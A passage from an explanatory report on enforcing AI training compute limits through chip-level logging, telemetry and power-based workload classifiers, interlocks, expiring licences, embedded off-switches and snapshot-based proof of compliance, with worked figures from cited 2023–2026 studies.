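For the first option, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and tracing the sources, and signs its hash, which must match the one in the log. If the auditor examined 500 random pieces of the 80-terabyte collection, the chance of hitting the hidden parameters would be about 95%. That only helps if the auditor recognises them, and an operator could disguise them as images, for example. Text written by another model is harder still to catch. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains artificial data, let alone which model produced it. (Data generated on monitored chips would be easier to deal with, since it could come with its own log.)

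With an enforced delay, nobody has to judge the content. An auditor only has to confirm having seen the hash at least, say, three months earlier, or the operator can date the hash by publishing it on a public blockchain. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chips halt each workload at 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine restarts, so the delays total 27 months if the first run starts at once, or 30 months if the data for the first run has to wait too.

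On 100,000 H100s, each run of 10^26 FLOP would last about 29 days. Adding 27 months of waiting would lengthen the whole project from nine and a half months to about three years.

That is a serious obstacle to exceeding the limit tenfold, but a developer who wanted only twice the limit would lose just three months. The operator could also train other models on the cluster during the wait. So the delay slows violations but doesn't enforce a firm ceiling. It also affects lawful developers, who would need an audit to train on recent news or conversations with users. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of data in without an explanation or a long delay, if the log keeps a total of them.

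A much shorter delay might be enough to stop an operator from secretly linking two clusters running at the same time. If a training step takes 1.2 seconds and the clusters exchange results at every step, a five-second delay makes each step about five times as long. But if they exchange results only once every 500 steps, the same delay adds less than 1% to the training time. The defence therefore works only against training methods that need frequent communication.

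### What the design takes for granted

The algorithm works only if all data entering or leaving a chip passes through a guarantee processor. Some network switches do calculations on the data they carry, such as adding up results from several chips, and these would need to keep logs as well.

The guarantee processors must also detect altered or missing logs, which requires cryptographic protection for the traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all the data on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power.

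Cryptography does not help if the local count is wrong. A compromised guarantee processor could understate its own chip's new work, although it could not lower the counts already in other chips' logs, because those logs keep the highest value. A falsely high count would spread through the cluster and stay there.

Nobody has reported deploying the algorithm, which Petrie and Aarne present as a sketch. Their plan for future work includes software to calculate how many operations contributed to an output, which would come after a trustworthy guarantee processor and a reliable record of what each chip has done.

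## Can monitoring tell what kind of work a chip is doing?

Monitoring can usually identify the kind of work a chip is doing if the operator isn't trying hard to hide it. In tests published in 2026, software using only a chip's power use and similar outward signs correctly distinguished training from other work 97% to 98% of the time, but it detected as little as 43% of the best-disguised training. A more reliable method, in which the developer declares every operation and the guarantee processor checks a sample, is still a research plan.

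The type of work matters because compute limits generally exempt inference, whereas the log described in the previous section counts all operations. Enforcing a limit on training compute requires both measuring the amount of computation and classifying it, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as two tasks with different technical requirements.

### Declaring each operation as it happens

In Petrie and Aarne's dynamic declaration, each calculation goes through four steps:

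1. The software declares what the chip is about to do, for example multiply two tables and write the result to a particular block of memory.
2. The chip does the work.
3. The guarantee processor reads a random part of the result, recalculates it and compares the two.
4. It adds the operation to a log, which links each block of data to the operations that produced it.

The guarantee processor checks the log against the ruleset from time to time. Data transferred between chips does not need to be recalculated, because the guarantee processors at both ends can authenticate it cryptographically.

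Random recomputation takes little computation because the guarantee processor can check one entry in a table of results without recalculating the rest. In the earlier example, multiplying 4 million tokens through a table of 16,384 × 16,384 parameters takes 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Recalculating one entry of the result takes 2 × 16,384 FLOP, about 65 billion times less. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 cores on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it could repeat about 0.5% of the work.

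A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a fraction f of the declared results are false, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − f)^n. With 1% of results false, 500 checks have a less than 1% chance of missing them all. With 0.01% false, reaching the same confidence takes 50,000 checks, or about 14 hours at one check a second. An operator with 10,000 H100s who wanted to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year would have to hide about 8% of the cluster's work.

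However, checking the declared results doesn't reveal undeclared operations. To find them, the guarantee processor would have to inspect every instruction sent to the chip, or look for blocks of memory that changed without a declared reason. It also needs accurate readings of the memory, and on some designs the data passes through other components that a skilled attacker might control. Petrie and Aarne list this as an open question. They also warn that badly timed checks could leave gaps, and that a design that avoids them might rule out efficient ways of running several operations at once.

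If the regulator trusts the chip to execute its instructions faithfully, the guarantee processor can skip the recalculation and simply record the instructions.

### The size of a full record

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and that each takes about a kilobyte to describe, so a record of one chip's work would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second. Over a 90-day run, that comes to about 78 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. But 100,000 chips working on one model would produce about a gigabyte every second, or 7.8 million gigabytes over the run, which is more than any guarantee processor could store.

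The figure of ten kernels a second may also be low. A chip that handled every layer of a 100-layer model would run at least 200 kernels per training step, one forward and one backward for each layer. With steps of 1.2 seconds, that is about 170 a second. (Training repeats nearly the same sequence at every step, though, so the record should compress well.)

The guarantee processors would therefore have to summarise the log as it grows. For a FLOP limit, the log of counts described in the previous section is enough, and it takes up 2.8 megabytes for 100,000 chips. For other rules, the guarantee processors could divide the analysis among themselves and run it at intervals, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the model. How well that works would depend on the rule.

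Petrie and Aarne think that dynamic logging with automatic checks would be the most significant breakthrough among the methods they considered. In a manual audit, the developer has to show code and data to outsiders, and skilled engineers have to spend time looking for hidden violations. A classifier avoids both problems but relies on patterns, so an operator could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. A restricted programming framework is more dependable but limits what developers can write. Dynamic logging would keep the developer's methods private, check the actual operations and allow ordinary code. But much of it has yet to be invented, so Petrie and Aarne suggest simpler methods for early deployment.

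### Inferring the type of work from outward signs

A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into types, needs no declaration. Training is recognisable because it repeats the same cycle at every step and, with its backward pass, uses roughly three times as much energy per token as just reading the text.

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested such a classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine telemetry readings that Nvidia's management software already provides: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going each way over the link to the host computer. Collecting these once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and it doesn't reveal the model or its training data.

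Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop part to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They classified the runs with a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training (its recall) and misclassified 3.06% of the non-training work as training (its false-positive rate).

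A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for a monitor that runs all the time. In a data centre where training made up 1% of the 30-second periods, about three quarters of the alarms would be false. A regulator could ignore isolated alarms and act only on persistent ones, since a long training run would set off the classifier repeatedly. But this approach works only if the errors are scattered, and a lawful workload that resembles training would probably cause persistent alarms too.

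The method worked well on GPU models that were not in the training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. A classifier trained on just one model did much worse, especially when they trained it on a consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre chip.

They also ran a five-round contest between the classifier and an evader who invented new disguises each round, for a total of 20 families of disguises. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, shown as a range where the share varied between disguises.

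| Round | Existing classifier | Retrained on examples of the same disguises | Retrained, but tested on a disguise it had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader has studied the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

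The classifier caught every disguise after training on examples of it, so an evader needed a new disguise to succeed. The multi-chip results are the most encouraging for a compute limit, because no one trains a very large model on a single chip. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, that scenario might be normal. Petrie and Aarne point out that a classifier would be hard to keep secret from a state, and that some agreements would require the whole mechanism to be open. A partial remedy is to keep the old readings and run each improved classifier over them. An operator who escaped detection this year could then be caught next year, which might deter operators who fear exposure.

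### Can the regulator trust the readings?

All of these results assume that nobody can falsify the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the signals, signatures on the data sent to the regulator, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on current chips, someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The 98.2% figure is therefore much more relevant to a cloud company watching its customers, who don't control the host, than to a regulator watching the company that owns the chips.

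Monfared and colleagues tried measurements that don't require trusting the GPU's own counters. An outside party sends the GPU a calculation that should take a known time, and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work. The test can detect activity but not its type, and the researchers describe the results as indicators of use rather than proof.

More detailed telemetry is available, but collecting it slows the chip. WAVE, a system that reads 24 performance counters for each kernel through Nvidia's profiling software, identified families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. That profiling carries the overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% mentioned earlier, whereas collecting Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals caused no measurable slowdown. WAVE's accuracy isn't comparable with theirs, because WAVE distinguished one kind of inference from another. A regulator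 could reduce the overhead by profiling only a sample. Profiling 0.1% of the work would add about 1% to 5% to the running time on one chip, but in a synchronised training run every other chip would have to wait for it. Profiling also has the same weakness as the standard readings, since the operator's own hardware produces the numbers.

### Measuring from outside the chip

A regulator can avoid that weakness by using its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, at about 10 million readings a second. They collected 1,610 recordings, or traces. Of these, 930 were of undisguised work and covered seventeen open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and twenty-five non-AI workloads. The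 other 680 were of disguised training.

On models that were not in its training data, the classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which is quieter than the steps around it. Accuracy was still about 95% when the probe was slowed to 38,000 readings a second.

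Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training, each time with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule for detecting the parameter update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. Because they designed that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, the improvement is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has thought of yet. In the models for which they reported the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

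The later study *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* found that such classifiers may not transfer well. Tom Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on new recordings from an H200. One caught the hidden training but also flagged every recording of a model reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed all of the best-hidden training.

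For Kimpson's own detector, the operator declares its permitted workloads, the regulator records the current each one draws, and the detector flags anything different. It is never taught what training looks like. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

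The false-alarm result is limited because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The detector raised no false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and the operator's disguises weren't tailored to the detector.

The method depends on good reference recordings. If the operator declares a workload that the regulator never recorded, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. A corrupted reference, however, can make the detector miss hidden training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with known training. They would also need recordings from several days, since a detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same inference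 work on other days. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared physics simulation would trigger one as readily as a forbidden training run.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter for a whole building. Their method looks for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, and it tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data from a meter taking two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

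The most effective of eight disguises went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. These results are promising for such a simple instrument, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it.

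### Training is not the same as exceeding the limit

Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to enforce a compute threshold. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the classifier correctly detects that 10,000 H100s spent 60 days training. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, they performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The classifier's output would be the same whether the operator trained one model with twice the permitted compute or four lawful models with half the limit each.

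The classifier could still clear many operators of suspicion. Performing 10^25 FLOP would take about 117,000 chip-days on H100s running at their maximum rate with 16-bit numbers, or half that with 8-bit numbers. If the classifier finds less training than this at a site, the site can't have trained a forbidden model from scratch on its own, but it could have contributed to one. O'Gara and colleagues note that a developer might spread its work over several data centres, and a classifier monitoring one of them can't tell whether another is training the same model.

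Measuring power more carefully doesn't establish how much computing a chip did either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on an Nvidia A100 that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of what the chip could have done in that time. They calculated an upper bound of 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

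The bound fell to 5.9% under much stricter conditions. The verifier would have to re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and be able to assume that any hidden work resembled types already measured. No one can yet observe clock speed reliably on a hostile operator's chips. Kimpson and colleagues didn't extend the bound to whole clusters, but if 5.9% held for 100,000 A100s, the hidden work could still reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

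The log from dynamic declaration would fill this gap by recording which operations updated a model's parameters and which earlier operations contributed to that model. A classifier's alarm is better suited to prompting an inspection than to stopping a run automatically, because a mistaken inspection harms the operator much less than a mistaken shutdown.

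## What does it take for a chip to stop a forbidden run?

To stop a run, a component has to cut the chip off from its data or instructions, even if the chip's owner wants the run to continue. Petrie and Aarne's design routes all traffic through the guarantee processor so that it can cut the chip off. To work against an unwilling owner, most proposals make permission expire, so that a chip stops unless it receives a new signed licence. Much of the necessary circuitry is standard, but the designs described here are still proposals, and only one has test results, which come from simulation.

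### The interlock

A guarantee processor that only observes a chip can raise an alarm but can't stop a run. Petrie and Aarne therefore place it on the chip's data path, where they call it an interlock. The full version can halt work by withholding data or instructions. It can work without relying on the details of the chip's internal design, which should make it easier to adapt to new chip models.

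The closer the interlock is to the processing cores, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card, which carries data between servers. Data-centre operators can swap this card for another manufacturer's, and current models contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But the largest cloud companies have built their own network hardware and protocols, and replacing those would be expensive.

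A network card doesn't carry the traffic between chips in the same server, or the instructions from the server's main processor, so an interlock on the card can't block either. This gap matters less when the compute limit is high, because a single server or rack would take years to reach it. Eight H100s in one server would need about 99 years to perform 10^25 FLOP at the rate used in earlier examples, and a rack of 72 linked chips, each five times as fast, would need more than two years. A faster run has to send data between racks, and the interlock can stop it by blocking that data. A much lower limit would require an interlock closer to the chip, since the eight H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about a year.

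### From the last permitted step to the halt

The operator in the earlier example trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 10,000 H100s, under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. With batches of 4 million tokens, each training step takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP and lasts 1.5 seconds. Late on day 29, the chips finish step 1,666,666, which brings the total to 9.999996 × 10^24 FLOP.

With an interlock beside each chip, the halt could go like this:

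1. The operator's software sends out the work for step 1,666,667.
2. Before each operation, the guarantee processor adds its cost to the total in the chip's log and compares the sum with the limit.
3. About one second into the step, the next operation would take the total past 10^25. The first guarantee processor to detect this blocks the operation, and its chip produces no more results.
4. The other chips need those results to continue, so the whole run stalls almost at once, even if some logs are slightly out of date.

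In this case the halt comes before the parameter update, so the chips still hold a complete model from the previous step. A halt during an update could leave some parameters changed and others not. The operator would then have to go back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. An operator that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose at most an hour of training. The interlock could let the operator export a final checkpoint after the halt, since copying data takes no floating-point operations.

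The exported checkpoint includes a certificate that records its count. Any chips that load it under the same ruleset start from that count and block further training. If the operator removes the certificate, the file is treated as outside data and is subject to the audit or delay described earlier.

Answering questions also takes computation, which the log would add to the model's total, so a simple rule would prevent anyone from using a model whose training stopped exactly at the limit. The ruleset could exempt inference, but then the guarantee processor would have to detect it. A developer could instead stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining 10^24 FLOP would let a server with eight H100s answer questions for about ten years, and restarting the server and reloading the model would reset the allowance.

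Chips working on other jobs keep running, because their logs contain nothing from the halted run. But if one of them accepted data from a halted chip, it would add that chip's log to its own and stop too. The guarantee processor should check a chip's log before accepting its data. Otherwise a mistake or sabotage could spread the halt across a data centre. The 10,000 halted chips are still usable because the operator can power-cycle them and start a different model from zero.

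The chips could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 with circuits that restrict its access to on-chip memory. Cutting a memory resource to one eighth reduced speed by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The added circuits were tiny, using under about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells). Ma and colleagues designed the mechanism to restrain misbehaving AI models and tested it only on inference.

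Throttling does less damage than a halt if the count is wrong, but mild throttling doesn't enforce a ceiling. The forbidden run has 58 days left when it reaches the limit. At a fifth of full speed, the rest would take 290 days. Ansari describes a harsher scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which unlicensed chips drop to 1% of their performance. At that speed, the rest would take about 16 years.

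### Licences that run out

A regulator may also want to stop chips for reasons that an interlock can't detect, such as theft or a failed audit. It could send the chips a stop signal, but Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block the signal, for instance by disconnecting the network.

An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip works only while it has a valid permission. An owner who blocks messages from the regulator also blocks renewals, so the chip stops when its current licence expires. The think tank CNAS (2024) compared such licences to product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some companies already use them for hardware.

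Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. The chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its memory.
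2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. If it has no valid licence, it refuses to compute and requests one.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

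Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about 6.3 days of use for an H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can email the regulator a list of chip identities and carry the licences into the building on a storage device.

Every AI chip can count clock cycles, and it can do so without telling one workload from another. A licence based on this count therefore limits how long a chip runs, not how large a model becomes. The regulator has to link the two, for example by renewing licences only for operators whose receipts show no run above the limit. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a narrower licence that permits only one particular training run.

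To stop its owner from reusing old licences, the chip needs a record of them that the owner can't erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, though there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If 100 are free and each licence uses one, each licence must last at least 18 days to cover five years. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it powers down. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new request containing a random number each time it starts, and accept only a licence issued for that request. It would then need no permanent record, but every restart would require a reply from the regulator.

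An owner could also save up licences to keep its chips running after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences to a chip only after receiving a signed statement from it that it has used its earlier ones.

The delay before a refusal takes effect depends on how much allowance the operator already holds. If the regulator issued 90-day licences at the start, the operator in the example could finish its 87-day run on one licence. With 6.3-day licences and no stockpile, a refusal on day 29 would stop the run by about day 35. Licensing is also risky for lawful operators, because a lost signing key or a long communications failure would eventually halt their chips too.

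### Thousands of small off-switches

Offline licensing in firmware relies on one meter and one halting mechanism, so an attacker who defeats either gains unlimited use of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip.

Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data packets left or right depending on the first digit of their address. The block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block doesn't perform its operation and the chip's calculations fail.

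To renew its allowance, a block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to the regulator through the chip's owner. The regulator signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance. An old licence doesn't work because its signature is for a different nonce. The block also has no secret key for an attacker to steal.

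The signature-checking circuit takes up most of the space in each block. Petrie cites a design with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, or 40,000 with a margin. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs so that one flaw doesn't unlock the whole chip. Some could use different encryption methods, and others could skip encryption and check licences against a long list of secret bits shared with the regulator beforehand.

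Chip area is therefore not the main obstacle. The blocks could go where timing is less critical, but adding thousands of them could still complicate the layout. The chip's designer would have to do much of this work. The blocks also have to be extremely reliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a defective one. Petrie expects the usual component testing to control this risk.

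Renewals also require data to leave the building. The nonces from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for 10,000 chips. The operator of a secure data centre might object, because random numbers look just like encrypted data and could conceal a leak. At one renewal a day, though, smuggling out a 500-gigabyte model this way would take about ten months.

As with ordinary licensing, the blocks can't tell a forbidden run from a lawful one. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work. Ansari classes both embedded off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D".

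### Limiting how many chips can work together

Some limits, such as a "fixed set" rule, don't require chips to count or classify anything. Under this rule, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a selected group of others, called a pod, which limits how fast an operator can train any one model. A pod of 256 H100s would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a pod of 1,000 would take about nine and a half months. The rule would affect inference much less, because a 250-billion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of seven H100s.

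Interlocks could enforce the pod through encryption, in a procedure Petrie and Aarne call encrypted cluster formation. The operator first declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then sends its list of recipients to an outside authority for approval, and the authority can set a bandwidth or time limit for each connection. The guarantee processor creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends the key only to the approved chips. Other chips on the network couldn't decrypt the data.

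Instead of relying on interlocks, a regulator could require slow cables between pods and send inspectors to check them. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, this would be much quicker to introduce than limits built into the chips, but it depends on continued oversight of each building. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as near-term and chip-level limits as speculative.

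Pods still need some outside connection, and a fast enough one would let them train a model together. Ansari reports one proposal to cap communication outside the pod at 1 gigabyte per second. The effect depends on whether the cap applies to each chip or to the whole pod. Suppose the pods in the example have 256 chips each and have to exchange 500 gigabytes at every 1.5-second training step. If the cap applies to each chip, the exchange takes about 2 seconds and the run takes a little over twice as long. If it applies to the whole pod, the exchange takes 500 seconds and the run takes more than 300 times as long.

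Even the stricter cap is becoming less effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research from Google DeepMind in which developers trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With this method, the 500-second exchange under the cap would shrink to an average of 5 seconds per step, and the 87-day run would take about a year. Ansari adds that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which cap would stop frontier training but allow other large-scale computing. A bandwidth cap is therefore better as a supplement to counting than as a replacement.

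A cluster limit could also protect small users. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset that always allows any computation on a small enough cluster with a slow enough outside connection. A chip whose licence or rules expired would fall back to this baseline instead of shutting down.

### Changing the rules on chips already in use

A compute limit will probably need to change as training methods improve, and the software that enforces it will need repairs. Phones and computers accept updates signed by their manufacturer. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers and ignores duplicates. If the rule is four out of five, no single party can change the limit or block a change, but any two together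 can block one. A minor adjustment, such as moving the threshold within an agreed range, could require fewer signatures than replacing all the software.

The operator still has to install the update, and may not want to if it sets a stricter limit. Each new licence therefore specifies a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if its firmware is older or if the chip has gone too long without a licence. Rollback protection, which prevents a device from returning to earlier firmware, stops the operator from updating to get the licence and then reinstalling the old rules.

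Shorter licences make updates take effect sooner. Suppose researchers find a flaw that makes the chips undercount, just after an operator with 10,000 H100s has renewed its licences. With 90-day licences, the operator could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the limit, before it had to install the fix. Weekly licences would reduce that to 2.4 × 10^24. An operator with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about three days, so the largest clusters would need even shorter licences.

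Licensing 10,000 chips would take 520,000 licences a year if they were weekly, and about 40,000 if they were quarterly. Software can handle that volume. The greater burden is at data centres with no outside connection for security reasons, where staff would have to bring in each batch. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licences could enter automatically and nothing could leave. Short licences also leave less time to fix a fault in the licensing system before lawful work stops.

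The parties might also fail to agree on the next update before the current one expires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that new rules last for perhaps three months and need the signatures of all the approving states, but that a majority could extend the existing rules. One state then couldn't shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

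The extension also creates a loophole, because a group of states could publicly approve a stricter limit and then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips were lost and can't report. Another possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. The details of such a device still need research.

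A baseline ruleset would make a deadlock less harmful, but it has to be permanent to protect users, so if it had a flaw, nobody could force them to install a fix. Petrie and Aarne also note that the level is hard to choose. A generous baseline would weaken the limit, and a very restrictive one would give users little protection.

Verification doesn't need a way to force updates. Suppose the parties lower the limit from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A blocking chip with the old ruleset would still allow runs of up to 10^25 FLOP. A chip that only issues receipts can keep the same software, because the regulator compares the totals with the new limit. If the counting software needs a repair, the operator can choose whether to install it. Each signed receipt identifies the software version that produced it, so the regulator can reject receipts from the old version. An operator that hasn't updated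 then can't prove that it complied.

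## How can an operator prove that it kept to the limit?

An operator has to prove that the work it declared happened as described, and that its chips did nothing else. It needs both proofs because an accurate record of one lawful run doesn't show what the chips did for the rest of the year, and a full timetable proves nothing if the entries are invented. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on this distinction. Both proofs cover only chips that the regulator knows about.

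The regulator can check declared work by re-running random samples of it, although nobody has proved that a clever operator couldn't fake the record. Showing that nothing else ran is harder, because the regulator has to know how much the chips could have done.

### Snapshots and a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme based on the contents of the chips' memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, which changes at every training step. A piece contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. The scheme works like this:

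1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies its piece of the model to the operator's storage and calculates a hash of the copy.
2. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
3. The operator keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order used, and checkpoints of the whole model.
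4. The regulator inspects a random sample of chips and reads their hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator must produce a training record that leads to a model containing that piece.

The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

The regulator needs to inspect only a few chips because a large run leaves traces on many. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and the regulator wants to detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. Even at the chips' maximum speed, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3.8% of the operator's capacity for the month. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used in the run will have saved one, which is about 3.6% of all the operator's chips. Inspecting 63 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of finding at least one with evidence of the run. Shavit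 puts the total at 771 inspections a year.

A snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. The figure of 771 therefore applies to runs that continue for another 10^25 FLOP after crossing a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who wants to catch smaller violations can do the calculation with a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

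Shavit estimated that monitoring a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Operators would have to keep records of small runs too, because a piece of a small model looks like a piece of a large one. Shavit found no simple way for the firmware to recognise training, so some chips used for other work would have to be exempt at first.

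### Re-running random segments

Repeating the whole run to check the record would take as much computation as the original, so the regulator repeats only part of it. Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning, which Jia and others devised in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model. The regulator picks two consecutive checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

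The arithmetic is the same as for the guarantee processor's random recalculations. If a fraction p of the segments are false, the probability that k checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1% false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 20,000 segments or 20 million.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for each check but takes up more storage. The lawful 200-billion-parameter run in the earlier examples has 2 million steps and uses 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, there are 20,000 segments, and re-running 300 of them takes 1.5% of the original computation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run them in about four days. At two bytes per parameter, the checkpoints would fill 8 million gigabytes, or several times that if they include the running averages that most training methods also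 need. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, storage falls to a tenth, but 300 checks take 15% of the original computation. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

Random checks are weak against a lie that needs only one false segment. Suppose the operator trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to pass it off as a lawful run. It could hand over a true record of the last third of training and claim that the model at the start of that record was the random starting point, and every segment in the record would pass the checks.

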